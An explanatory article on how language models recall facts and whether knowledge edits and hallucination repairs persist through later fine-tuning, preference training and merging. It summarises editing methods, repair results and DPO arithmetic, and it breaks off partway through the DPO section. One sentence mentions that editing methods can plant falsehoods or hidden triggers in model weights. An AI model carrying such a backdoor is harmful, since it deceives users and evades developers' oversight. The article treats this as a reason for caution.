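# Whether fixes for hallucination survive later fine-tuning and preference training

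## How a model recalls a fact and what is done to it after release

A large language model predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Training on a very large body of writing sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, and stores many facts in them. When a user asks a question without supplying a document, the model can answer only from its weights. Sometimes the answer is fluent but wrong, an error called a hallucination. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, distinguish unfaithful hallucinations, which depart from a text the user supplied, from non-factual ones, which contradict established knowledge about the world. From here on, "hallucination" means the non-factual kind.

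Developers can sometimes correct one wrong fact, or several thousand, without retraining the model from scratch. A fix here means any change that makes a model answer correctly where it previously answered wrongly. An edit is a change written directly into the weights to alter chosen facts. Researchers often test editing methods by inserting false facts, and those changes also count as edits.

The repaired model then usually goes through more training, often by people who don't know about the fix. Researchers have directly measured how one common kind of later training, supervised fine-tuning, affects such fixes. Few have done the same for preference training, so much of what can be said about it is inferred from related results.

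### From a prompt to a prediction

In the prompt "The capital city of France is", an example from Yu and colleagues, France is the subject, "capital city" is the relation, and Paris is the attribute the model should supply.

The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Treating each word as one token is close enough here. The model looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token, and these six vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Nearly all current language models share this design, called the transformer, and differ in size. GPT-J, an older open model that researchers still often edit, has 28 layers and 6 billion weights.

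Each layer contains attention heads and a feed-forward network, also called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Attention heads move information between positions. A head at the position of "is" can draw only on that position and earlier ones. It computes a weight for each, then brings over a weighted mixture of the information there. The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by one weight matrix, applies a simple non-linear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

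Neither component overwrites the vector. Each adds to it, so that for any one position

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

where hₗ is the vector after layer l, aₗ is what the attention heads of that layer contributed and mₗ is what the MLP contributed. The vector is a running sum. Whatever an early layer writes into it stays there for later layers to read, unless something later cancels it. This matters a good deal for fixes, because an edit to one MLP changes a single term of the sum, and the effect on the answer depends on what all the layers above do with that term.

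After the last layer, the model scores the vector at the final position, the one for "is", against every token in its vocabulary (about 50,000 for GPT-J). A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. If "Paris" has the highest probability, the model will most likely print it.

### Enrichment and extraction

The vector for "is" initially contains no information about France. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) worked out how the answer gets there by disabling parts of the computation in GPT-2 and GPT-J and observing how the prediction changed. They used about 1,200 queries for each model.

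Most of the early processing happens at the last token of the subject, here "France". The MLPs of the lower layers add many attributes of the subject to its vector, a step called knowledge enrichment. Geva and colleagues identified these attributes by converting the vectors into vocabulary tokens. The vector for "Iron Man" yielded tokens such as Marvel, Ultron, Avenger, armor and Stark. In the upper-middle layers, nearly half of the 50 top-ranked tokens appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Cancelling the early MLP contributions cut that share by about 88%, while cancelling attention cut it by less than 30%.

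Meanwhile, information about the relation travels to the last position. In the upper layers, attention heads at that position then read the enriched subject vector and pass on the attribute that fits the relation, a step called answer extraction. In GPT-2, for 68.2% of the queries, at least one layer's attention output had the model's eventual answer as its top token. The same answer ranked only about 1,000th, on average, in the subject vector, so the heads were selecting it rather than copying the top-ranked token. The two steps together make up the factual recall pipeline.

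Either step can fail. Enrichment fails when the MLPs add too little information about the subject for the heads to select the right attribute, which tends to happen with obscure subjects. Extraction fails when the right attribute is present but the heads promote a different one. Yu and colleagues traced both failures in three models and found that when extraction fails, the wrong answer is often more strongly associated with the subject than the right one. Suppose a model completes "The capital city of Australia is" with "Sydney". Extraction failed if the lower layers had added Canberra as an attribute, and enrichment failed if they had not.

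The two-step picture is simplified, and some of what it leaves out matters for fixes. Geva and colleagues studied only queries that the models answered correctly, and those models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, are small and old. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) attributes extraction to separate heads, some attending mostly to the subject, some mostly to the relation and some to both. The heads' contributions add up, and single heads regularly promote attributes irrelevant to the question. On this account, the right answer is chosen because it has the highest total, and fairly small changes to a few heads could change the result when totals are close. Wang, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Dissecting How LLMs Recall Factual Knowledge for Real World Questions*, found a similar sequence on reasoning datasets and traced most errors to models selecting the wrong item even though they had the relevant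 knowledge.

The roles of attention and MLPs also differ between model families. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated the tracing on 17 models. In GPT and LLaMA models, early MLPs did most of the enrichment, as expected. In Qwen models, and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, attention in the earliest layers contributed more than the MLPs. Editing MLP weights in a Qwen model may therefore change components that contribute less to recall. The edit may still work, since Geva and colleagues point to earlier work in which editors changed a fact by altering layers other than those where tracing had located it. But the edit and the original fact can then be stored in different parts of the model, and later training may strengthen either.

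### The chain of training

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in training. Most developers publish only the last one or the last few. The Allen Institute for AI published the full series for its Olmo 3 models, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes it stage by stage, so it is a convenient example.

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text. It then continues this training in two shorter stages, one on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and one on 50 or 100 billion tokens to teach it to handle long documents. The resulting base model continues text well but follows instructions poorly. The model learns nearly all of its facts in these three stages.

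Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trains on example inputs paired with the outputs it should produce, and each step raises the probability of the example output. SFT on instructions and responses is called instruction tuning. In preference training, the model trains on two or more responses to the same prompt, along with a judgment by people or another model of which is better. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a widely used method, raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one, measuring both against a frozen copy of the starting model. Neither objective contains a term for truth, so a preference for a longer or more polite answer changes the weights just as a preference for a correct one does.

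Reinforcement learning comes last in Olmo 3. The model writes its own responses, receives a score for each, and adjusts its weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. For mathematics or code, a program can check the answer and assign the score. Some models use a different order or skip stages. The institute also released "RL-Zero" versions, which go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. For the 32-billion-weight reasoning model, pretraining and the two stages after it took about 47 days. Post-training took only about nine, but it comes after any fix made to the base model.

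A model can change after release in two ways. In the first, the developer publishes a base or finished model, and other people download it and train it further. Whoever made the fix has no control over this training and may never learn of it. In the second, the developer runs the model as a service and periodically updates it with more post-training, further edits or new data. The developer then holds every checkpoint and can repeat its tests after each update.

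Both use much the same methods to change the weights. Full fine-tuning lets every weight change. An adapter leaves the original weights frozen and trains a small set of added ones. The most common kind, LoRA, adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, to a weight matrix W, so that the layer computes (W + BA)x for an input x. DoRA, a variant, treats the size and direction of the weights separately. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (Cheng, Youssef and colleagues, 2025) notes that cloud providers and model hubs such as Hugging Face distribute adapters as small add-on files. An organisation can keep one base model and attach a different adapter for each task or client.

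Merging and compression involve no training themselves, but both change the weights that store an edit. Merging combines the weights of several models into one, often by averaging. The Olmo team merged two parallel runs partway through its own training chain. Compression reduces the computing resources needed to run a model by storing each weight with fewer bits or by removing weights that seem to matter little.

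### Three outcomes for a fix

After any of these changes, a fix may still work, meaning that the model gives the intended answer, ideally however the user phrases the question. The fix may also be gone from the weights, or it may still be there even though the model no longer uses it or gives the intended answer.

Adapters show the last possibility clearly. If an edit is written as an added matrix E, the edited layer computes (W + E)x, and with a LoRA adapter on top it computes (W + E + BA)x. E is unchanged, but the adapter can cancel its effect in this layer, or adapters in other layers can change the answer. Removing the adapters restores the fix. After full fine-tuning, the edit can't be separated this cleanly from later changes, so "gone" can only be defined practically, for instance as the model relearning the fact no faster than a fact it never learned.

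There is good evidence that models hold facts they fail to state, though none of it comes from studies of fixes. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could usually reproduce it in at least one of two tasks that restored its original context, and as known only if the model usually answered all four direct and reversed questions about it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 25–33% without step-by-step reasoning before the answer. Part of that gap follows from the definitions, because a fact has to pass only one task to count as encoded but all four questions to count as known. But the definitions can't explain why reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that the models encoded but could not recall directly.

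Later training can stop a model from producing facts it still stores. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) reports a model whose accuracy on an old task fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 training steps on a new one. To test whether the knowledge was lost, the researchers briefly retrained the model on half of the old data and tested it on the other half, which the retraining alone could not have taught it. They concluded that the knowledge had survived.

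*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) offers a mechanism for how later training disrupts recall. They trained a small transformer on invented biographies and then on new biographies only. When the new answers covered only part of the range of the old ones, recall of old facts with answers outside that part collapsed, partly recovered without the model seeing any old fact again, and later declined permanently. In their simplified model, every subject's vector shares a common component of strength α, and each old fact's internal vector initially moves at the rate −αδ, where δ is the average error on the new facts. The old facts therefore shift together, which makes their answers unreadable but hardly changes their positions relative to one another. The shift shrinks once the model has learned the new facts. Meanwhile, slower changes specific to each fact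 accumulate and cause the lasting damage. Measuring accuracy at a single moment cannot distinguish this damage from the temporary shift. It is unclear how far these findings apply to edits, because the models in these experiments learned each fact from many examples through ordinary training, whereas an edit forces a fact into a few layers in one step.

Comparisons of real models before and after post-training also suggest that much of what a model represents survives. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, mapped where Llama-3.1-8B holds simple facts, such as which country a city is in, and the maps for the base and post-trained versions correlated at about 0.98 or higher. Internal vectors from the base model nearly always still worked when the team transplanted them into the post-trained one. Transplants in the other direction often failed, which suggests that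 post-training had added new representations beside the old. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found that post-training mainly changed how models turn what they represent into an answer. This made them worse at judging whether a person or an AI had written a text, but better at judging negated statements. Judging authorship requires no recalled facts. Judging whether a statement is true does draw on them, but the model only has to classify the statement, not supply a missing fact. If fixes behave like ordinary facts, post-training should leave many of them in place and change whether the model uses them, but neither study tested this by putting a fix into a model.

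The question is what share of the facts that a fix corrected the model still answers as intended after it is trained, merged or compressed for an unrelated purpose, and whether the fix is gone or merely unused where it does not. The purpose must be unrelated because training on contradictory facts would overwrite a fix by design. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025), one of the direct studies, therefore removed from its training data anything that touched the edited facts, and it still found edits vulnerable.

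Whether a fix survives later training affects how much work it requires. The 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 base model has at least seven released descendants, not counting copies trained outside the institute: a reasoning model, an instruction model and five RL-Zero versions. If a fix in the base model decays during later training, each descendant needs its own test and perhaps its own repair. A different prompt or a little retraining may be enough if the fix is still present but unused, but if it is gone, someone has to make it again. Cheng and colleagues, who found that edits generally decay under fine-tuning, also give a reason not to want edits to be permanent. Editing methods can plant falsehoods or hidden triggers, and if these survived all later training, they would remain in every tuned copy.

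## Making the fix and recording what it achieved

To tell whether a fix has decayed, we need to know how well it worked at the start. Yu and colleagues provide the fullest example for the recall pipeline. They diagnosed which step had failed in three models, then trained the models to correct it.

### Finding the step that failed

The researchers used about 80,000 incomplete sentences from ParaRel, a dataset with several wordings of each fact. They included only relations with a single right answer, such as the location of a company's headquarters. They tested GPT-J, Pythia and the chat version of Llama-2, which each have 6 to 7 billion weights. They counted an answer as correct if the model's most likely capitalised token began the right answer. Llama-2 got 49.7% right, GPT-J 26.6% and Pythia 24.8%.

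To separate enrichment failures from extraction failures, the team read the MLP outputs with the logit lens, a technique that applies the model's final scoring step to a vector from an earlier layer. For the MLP output mₗ at the last token of the subject in layer l, it computes

p = softmax(E · LayerNorm(mₗ))

where LayerNorm rescales the vector and E holds one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary. This ranks the whole vocabulary by how strongly that MLP output favours each token. Yu and colleagues took the best rank that the right answer reached in any layer. If it never entered the top 1% (320 tokens for Llama-2, 502 for the other two), they classed the error as an enrichment failure. If it did, the model had found the answer and then failed to select it, so they classed the error as an extraction failure.

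By this rule, 22.1% of Llama-2's errors were enrichment failures and 77.9% were extraction failures. Pythia's split was similar, at 30.2% and 69.8%. In GPT-J, 67.3% were enrichment failures and 32.7% were extraction failures, which the team attributed to GPT-J having less world knowledge.

These shares are rough. In a 32-layer model, a token has 32 chances to rank in the top 1%, and it would do so at least once about 28% of the time if its ranks were random and independent. Real ranks are neither random nor independent, but some "extraction failures" may still be cases where the model never properly retrieved the answer. Yu and colleagues also acknowledge that the logit lens is only an approximation, especially in early layers.

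The answer key has errors too. It lists an extraction failure where Llama-2 completed a sentence about Vladimir Nabokov's birthplace with "Russia". The dataset gives Germany, but Nabokov was born in Saint Petersburg, so the model was right. Another prompt, "Korrespodent is formed in", counts as an enrichment failure because the model continued with "April" when the dataset's answer was a country. The team used other data for the repair, but anyone who trains on an unchecked answer key may replace a correct answer with a false one.

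The logit lens can show that a component's output resembles an answer, but not that the model relies on it. To test that, Yu and colleagues used causal patching, which swaps internal outputs between runs of a model. They first ran each wrongly answered query as usual, saved the output of every MLP and attention layer, and computed

d = log [p(o′) / p(o)]

where o′ is the wrong answer and o the right one. A positive d means that the model prefers the wrong answer. They then added random noise to the subject's input vectors and kept the noise samples that lowered d. Finally, they copied one component's output between the normal and noisy runs and measured how far d moved. Lower-layer MLPs at the subject mattered most for enrichment failures, and upper-layer attention at the last position mattered most for extraction failures.

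This agrees with the diagnosis from the logit lens, although the paper describes the direction of the copying in two incompatible ways. The noise lowered d from 11.7 to 2.3 on average, but at 2.3 the wrong answer is still about ten times as likely as the right one.

For enrichment failures, 86% of the noise samples failed to make the model prefer the right answer, compared with 45% for extraction failures. The model therefore seems closer to switching to the right answer in extraction failures. That could make these failures easier to repair, but also make the repairs easier for later training to undo. Yu and colleagues tested neither possibility.

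### Training the repair

Their repair, Mechanistic Hallucination Mitigation (MHM), is fine-tuning with an extra loss. A loss is a number that training tries to reduce. For a question x, the right answer o and the model's own wrong answer o′, the extra loss is

M = −Σ log pₘ(o | x) − Σ log [pₐ(o | x) / pₐ(o′ | x)]

and the full loss is

L = N + λM

Here pₘ is the probability obtained by applying the logit lens to a layer's MLP output, and pₐ is the same for its attention output. Both sums run over layers 20 to 25. The MLP term shrinks as the MLP outputs give the right answer more probability. The attention term shrinks as the attention outputs give the right answer more probability relative to the wrong one. N is the ordinary SFT loss, the average negative log-probability of the tokens in the question and its true answer, and λ sets the weight of the extra loss. The team set λ to 1 and used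 only the first token of each answer in M.

The attention term resembles the comparison in DPO, but it doesn't use a frozen copy of the model to limit how far training changes the model. It also has no lower limit, because training can always reduce it further by making the wrong answer less likely. Making "Sydney" less likely as the capital of Australia could, for instance, damage the model's answer about the country's largest city. This kind of fix therefore needs tests on facts it was not meant to change.

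Training can change weights outside the chosen layers, because an output at layer 25 depends on all the layers below it and the paper mentions no frozen weights. Unlike an edit to one or two matrices, this fix therefore has no clear set of edited layers to inspect or protect later.

### What the repair achieved

Yu and colleagues repaired each model on questions it had answered wrongly from Natural Questions, a benchmark of real Google searches, and TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions designed to attract common misconceptions, such as what happens to someone who eats watermelon seeds. On Natural Questions, the model had to write an answer of up to 20 tokens that contained the true answer. On TruthfulQA, it only had to give the true answer a higher average probability per token than the false ones.

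Their "effectiveness" score is efficacy measured on paraphrases. It is the share of training questions, reworded by GPT-4, that the repaired model answered correctly. Specificity is the share of originally correct answers that stayed correct. They compared MHM with plain SFT on the same data and with MEND, an editing method described below.

| Model | Method | Effectiveness, Natural Questions (%) | Effectiveness, TruthfulQA (%) | Specificity, Natural Questions (%) | Specificity, TruthfulQA (%) |
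|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | MHM | 47.6 | 48.2 | 95.5 | 95.6 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | SFT | 41.8 | 44.1 | 82.3 | 96.5 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | MEND | 39.8 | 33.7 | 86.9 | 40.5 |
| Pythia-6.9B | MHM | 46.9 | 45.9 | 92.4 | 93.5 |
| Pythia-6.9B | SFT | 37.9 | 34.7 | 89.9 | 96.7 |
| Pythia-6.9B | MEND | 34.3 | 25.4 | 91.8 | 50.4 |
| GPT-J | MHM | 43.8 | 49.7 | 89.4 | 95.8 |
| GPT-J | SFT | 34.4 | 46.0 | 86.0 | 92.3 |
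| GPT-J | MEND | 36.7 | 33.3 | 89.2 | 83.7 |

MHM repaired more errors than SFT in all six comparisons, by 3.7 to 11.2 percentage points. Its clearest advantage in preserving correct answers was for Llama-2 on Natural Questions, where SFT made nearly 18% of previously correct answers wrong, compared with 4.5% for MHM. On TruthfulQA, SFT preserved slightly more correct answers for Llama-2 and Pythia. TruthfulQA has only 817 questions and the paper gives no margins of error, so the smallest differences there could be due to chance.

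More than half of the errors remained in every case. Llama-2 still failed on 52.4% of the paraphrased Natural Questions items, and no model answered more than 49.7% correctly. The team scored only paraphrases, so some of these failures may be on questions that the model had learned to answer only in the training wording. The team did not report how many enrichment and extraction failures the repair corrected, or how each part of the loss performed alone.

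The starting level affects how to read any later test. Suppose a model made 1,000 errors and the fix corrected 476 of them. If 428 of those are still right after more training, the retention rate is about 90%. Dividing by 1,000 instead gives 42.8%, which makes the fix look far weaker than it was. But plain SFT initially achieved roughly 42.8% too, so a fix can have a high retention rate and still provide only a modest benefit.

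Yu and colleagues repaired Pythia and GPT-J, which were base models, and Llama-2-7B-chat, which had already gone through instruction tuning. They did not train any of the repaired models further, so we don't know whether this fix lasts, including when a developer repairs a base model and then turns it into an assistant.

Most direct evidence on whether fixes survive later training comes from edits to a few chosen weight matrices, so it applies to MHM only by analogy. A change spread over many layers might withstand damage to any one of them, or it might be more vulnerable because later training is bound to alter some of the same weights.

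### Writing facts into the weights

Most of the editing methods discussed here change W, the second matrix of an MLP. W's input vector is called the key, k, and its output, Wk, is called the value. On this view, W works like a lookup table in which the key for "Australia" retrieves a value that contains attributes of Australia.

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) changes one entry. It takes the key at the last token of the subject and searches for a value v that makes the model give the new answer. It then adds to W the matrix

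ΔW = (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

where C summarises the keys that occur in a large body of ordinary text. Multiplying ΔW by k gives exactly v − Wk, so the edited matrix returns v for that key. For another key, the change shrinks as the key becomes less similar to k, with C defining similarity. "Rank one" means that the added matrix is a single column times a single row, like a LoRA adapter of the smallest possible width merged into the weights.

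*CoRect* (Ma, Zhang and Nie, 2026) describes the effect as adding an extra vector, pointing towards the wanted answer, to the model's running sum. It also stresses that the method requires knowing that answer in advance. ROME can therefore correct a known error, but it can't make a model more accurate on questions nobody has checked.

ROME acts at the subject, where enrichment happens, whatever caused the error. If Llama-2 has retrieved Canberra but selects Sydney, ROME makes Canberra so prominent in the subject's vector that the attention heads select it, but doesn't repair the faulty selection. If later training weakens the edit, the original cause of the error may still be there.

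MEMIT (Mass Editing Memory in a Transformer) writes thousands of facts at once and spreads the change over several layers, in GPT-J within layers 4 to 9. If the columns of K are the keys of the new facts and the columns of V their wanted values, the change to a layer is

Δ = (V − WK) Kᵀ (C + KKᵀ)⁻¹

MEMIT balances storing the new values, represented by KKᵀ, against preserving the model's behavior on ordinary text, represented by a suitably weighted C. It therefore need not match any new value exactly.

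AlphaEdit makes the protection of old facts stricter. Let K₀ contain the keys of facts to preserve. AlphaEdit multiplies the change by a matrix P, chosen so that PK₀ = 0, which gives

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

The layer's output for those keys therefore stays the same. The directions P leaves open are called the null space of the old keys. In practice the equation holds approximately, because AlphaEdit also allows changes in directions where the old keys have only small components. The constraint protects old facts during editing but does not prevent later training from undoing the edit.

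MEND trains a small second network, called a hypernetwork, to edit the model. The hypernetwork takes the gradient for a new fact, which is the set of weight changes that one step of ordinary fine-tuning would make, and turns it into a more targeted change. It learns to do this beforehand from many example edits. Yu and colleagues applied MEND to the last three MLPs of each model, and it did badly on TruthfulQA in the results above. MALMEN extends the approach to large batches of edits. It computes a separate change for each fact and uses least squares to find the combination that fits them best, so conflicting changes interfere less than if they were added up.

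Ordinary fine-tuning can also edit facts in a model, though researchers long thought it did this poorly. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) attributes that reputation to the order of training. Earlier studies trained on one fact until the model had learned it, then moved to the next, and each new fact tended to overwrite older ones. Yang and colleagues instead went through all the facts repeatedly, as in normal training. With 1,000 facts in Llama-3-8B, this raised the success rate of one fine-tuning method from 75.3% to 99.7%, and that of another, which trains an adapter, from 3.8% to 90.5%.

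They also chose which weights to train and used batches of examples, and they report that the resulting method beat the best competing method by about 34 percentage points on average. The competing methods included MEMIT and AlphaEdit, according to Yang's (2026) slides on the work. An edit can succeed on the trained wording and still transfer poorly to paraphrases. In Qwen2.5-7B, one editing method reached 99.9% on the edited prompts of a dataset of false facts but only 35.4% on paraphrases.

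### Where to make the change

The choice of layers in ROME and MEMIT comes from causal tracing, a form of patching meant to locate where a model stores a fact. The method adds noise to the subject until the model no longer gives the right answer, restores the internal vectors at one place, and measures how much of the answer's probability returns. Editing where the effect is largest seems natural.

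Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J answered correctly. For each fact, they traced the effect through the layers, then used ROME to insert a false answer at each of nine layers separately. They scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of the false answer, as a share of the largest possible rise.

Tracing did not predict where edits would work. At layer 6, which ROME usually edits, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative, at −0.13. In most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised that to only 94.8%. ROME averaged above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so much of that variation probably reflects failure at the last layer rather than small differences among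 the others. Edits with ROME and MEMIT worked even though tracing had placed many of the facts well outside the layers these methods edit.

Hase and colleagues then changed the editing task to resemble tracing more closely. In the closest version, the edit had to restore the true answer despite noise in the subject. Tracing results were now related to editing success, but the choice of layer still predicted success far better.

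Yang and colleagues found a compatible result with fine-tuning. They trained 1,000 facts into Llama-3-8B at 160 places, covering every layer and five choices of component, and did the same in two other models. Training at nearly every place gave almost perfect success on the trained questions. Success on paraphrases was highest in early layers, roughly 3 to 8, with a smaller peak around layers 20 to 25. General abilities such as mathematics and translation suffered least when they trained a single MLP matrix in a later layer. The location of an edit therefore matters mainly for how well it generalizes and what side effects it has.

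These findings also weaken Yu and colleagues' explanation for their own success. MHM beat plain SFT, but they did not report applying the same loss to randomly chosen layers, so the gain could come from the extra training signal rather than from aiming it at the failed step. Anyone making a fix has more reason to try several layers and compare the results than to trust a diagnosis of where the fact is stored. None of these experiments tested whether fixes in some locations survive later training better than fixes in others.

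### Whether editing corrects real hallucinations

Inserting a false fact shows that a method can change an answer, but not that it can correct a mistake the model actually makes. Even test sets of true facts often contain questions that the model already gets right. In *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that Llama-2-7B correctly answered 37% to 61% of the questions in three popular editing datasets before any edit.

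The researchers built a new benchmark, HalluEditBench, from verified errors. They started with 143,557 facts from Wikidata, a public database, and removed those with more than one right answer. They turned the rest into questions and kept the ones that a given model got wrong. This produced more than 12,000 errors each for Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. They then tested seven editing methods on about 2,000 errors per model. Efficacy, the share of these questions a model answers correctly, was zero before editing because the benchmark includes only questions the model got wrong.

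A fine-tuning editor that scored about 100% on the older datasets corrected only around 60% of the real errors in Llama-2 and Mistral, and MEMIT's score dropped by a similar amount. ROME did better than MEMIT. The two best methods, in-context editing (ICE) and GRACE, don't change the model's weights. ICE puts the correct fact in the prompt. GRACE stores corrections in a separate table and substitutes a stored internal vector when a query resembles an earlier one.

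Correcting a model's answer to one question often failed to improve its answers to related ones. The team also asked each question in other forms, including rewordings, yes-or-no questions, multiple choice and reversed questions. Only ICE improved these scores by much. GRACE, which scored highest on the original wording, made them worse. On questions that needed the corrected fact as one step in a longer chain, most methods scored below the unedited model. For example, a model that now names the right chief scientist of OpenAI may still give the previous one's birthplace.

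The edits also changed other answers about the same subject. Huang and colleagues asked about a well-known but unrelated attribute of the subject and counted how often the answer stayed the same. In Llama-3 and Mistral, every method except ICE and one of the three fine-tuning editors scored below 40%. The test is strict and differs from specificity because it counts any changed answer against the method, even a change from wrong to right. But the low scores are consistent with how ROME and MEMIT work. The key they change belongs mainly to the subject, so questions about its other attributes can also trigger the edit.

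Finally, the team told the edited models up to ten times that their answer was wrong. ROME and MEMIT edits held up well in Llama-3 and Mistral, but every method collapsed in Llama-2. ICE and GRACE were weak on this test despite their high initial scores. The test doesn't show whether edits survive later training, which changes the weights, but the differences between models show that a result in one may not hold in another.

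### Fixes that leave the weights alone

ICE and GRACE act at inference, while the model is answering. Other inference-time fixes alter the recall pipeline as it runs. In *Paths Not Taken*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) developed one for Llama-3.2-3B, which often gets a fact right in English but wrong in other languages. They tested 2,862 prompts covering ten relations in English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish.

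A logit lens analysis showed that the model tends to retrieve an English answer first, most clearly around layer 21, and then converts it into the language of the question. In 21.7% of the errors, the right English answer appeared but the conversion failed, and in the other 78.3% the model never found the right English answer.

Lu and colleagues made a vector for each problem. For failed conversions, they averaged the model's internal vectors at the last position over many direct requests for translation, did the same for factual questions, and took the difference:

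Δ = (mean for translation) − (mean for factual recall)

Adding Δ at layer 21 shifts the model's processing towards how it handles a translation request. When the English answer was right, the share of correct final answers rose from 39.6% to 67.7%. The fix for failed retrieval takes the vectors at the last position of prompts with five solved examples, averages them, and adds twice this average at layer 3. This helps trigger recall of a fact without supplying the fact itself.

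Together the two vectors raised accuracy by 19 percentage points on average and by 37.6 in the weakest language. Fine-tuning reached higher accuracy overall, and putting five solved examples in the prompt also worked better than the vectors. The evidence comes from one small model, and the method helps only where the model already has the knowledge.

Yu and colleagues tested DoLa as a general-purpose alternative to MHM. DoLa compares the predictions of later and earlier layers to bring out factual answers. On TruthfulQA, it repaired slightly more errors than MHM in Pythia, somewhat fewer in Llama-2 and far fewer in GPT-J. On Natural Questions, it did much worse than MHM in all three models, and Llama-2 lost about 30% of the answers it had previously got right.

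Later training can't overwrite a vector or table stored outside the weights, but it can make one useless. Lu and colleagues computed their vectors from one checkpoint and chose layers that suited it. GRACE works only if a new query produces an internal vector close to a stored one. If training shifts the model's internal vectors, the added vector may point the wrong way, or GRACE may no longer match the query to its stored entry. Du and colleagues reported successful transplants from base to post-trained models, which suggests that some such fixes would carry over, though nobody in these studies tried it. Recomputing the vectors takes only a set of prompts and no training. The larger practical problem is that someone who downloads only the weights doesn't receive the fix.

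### The record to keep

For every question the fix was meant to correct, the record should contain the exact prompt, the intended answer with its source, and the model's answers before and after the fix. The Nabokov example shows why the source matters. Questions the fix failed to correct should be marked as failures, so that later wrong answers to them are not counted as regressions. The record should also include the settings for generating answers and the scoring rule, since a model can choose the right answer from fixed options, as TruthfulQA requires, and still write the wrong one.

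Paraphrases need their own scores, and at least some should stay out of the training data. The forms that Huang and colleagues used are a good starting set, since a fix can work in one form and fail in another even before any later training. Without those initial scores, a developer could blame the next round of training for a weakness that was already there.

The untouched facts tested should include some that are closely related to the corrected one. If the fix corrects the model's answer about Australia's capital, these might be Australia's largest city, its currency and the capital of New Zealand. A broader sample of questions that the model answered correctly before the fix will pick up more general damage. The record should include each answer as well as the total number of correct answers, because the total can stay the same when gains and losses cancel out.

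Internal scores saved at the time of the fix can help a developer tell later whether a missing answer is gone or still stored but unused. Following Yu and colleagues, a developer can record the best rank of the right answer in the MLP outputs at the subject, and how strongly attention at the last position favours it over the wrong one, layer by layer. If a later model fails but the right answer still ranks high at the subject, the problem is more likely to be in extracting the answer than in storing it. These scores need careful interpretation after an MHM repair, because the training directly raised the logit-lens readings in layers 20 to 25. Readings from other layers and patching tests give a more independent check.

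The last item to keep is the unfixed checkpoint, alongside the fixed one. A developer can then give both the same later training and use the unfixed copy to see what that training does on its own. The new data might teach the model that Canberra is the capital, and then a right answer from the fixed copy wouldn't prove that the fix survived. If the fix was an edit to known matrices, subtracting the unfixed weights from the fixed ones also recovers exactly what the edit added.

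## What preference training and reinforcement learning do to the fix

No one seems to have published an experiment that tests whether repaired facts in a model survive preference training or reinforcement learning done for an unrelated purpose. Researchers have run such tests for supervised fine-tuning, and edits generally decayed. The evidence on preference training and reinforcement learning is indirect, and comes partly from the mathematics of the training objectives and partly from studies that measured something else. The closest test applied reinforcement learning to edited models, but it rewarded them for giving the edited answers.

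### How DPO moves an answer

DPO trains on a prompt x with a preferred response a and a rejected response b. The loss for one such pair is

L = −log σ(βm)

m = log [π(a | x) / π(b | x)] − log [πᵣ(a | x) / πᵣ(b | x)]

Here π is a response's probability under the model in training, and πᵣ is its probability under the reference model, a frozen copy that is usually the checkpoint where preference training began. σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a setting, often 0.1. m measures how far the model has moved from the reference model towards the preferred response, and the loss falls as m grows.

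Suppose a repaired model names Canberra as Australia's capital 80% of the time and Sydney, the old error, 10% of the time. A rater prefers the Sydney answer. When training starts, m is 0 and the loss is 0.69. By the time the two answers are equally likely, m is log 8, or about 2.08. With β at 0.1, the loss has fallen only to 0.59, and the push towards Sydney is still about 90% as strong as at the start.

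Raters often disagree, and then the loss has a lowest point. If a share q of them prefers Sydney, training that ran to completion on this pair would end at

π(Sydney) / π(Canberra) = [πᵣ(Sydney) / πᵣ(Canberra)] × [q / (1 − q)]^(1/β)

Suppose q is 75%. With β at 1, the right-hand side is 1/8 × 3, so Canberra remains nearly three times as likely as Sydney. With β at 0.1, it is 1/8 × 3^10, or 1/8 × 59,049, so Sydney becomes about 7,400 times as likely as Canberra. Real training stops long before that point, but it moves the odds in the same direction.

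### What the reference model protects

If raters split evenly between the two answers, the second factor is 1 and training moves the model to the reference model's odds. Those odds are 8 to 1 for Canberra if the reference is the fixed checkpoint, but they might be 8 to 1 for Sydney if it is the unfixed one. The old error would then return even though the raters had no preference for it. A developer could accidentally cause this by fixing a checkpoint but leaving the older copy as the reference in the training script.

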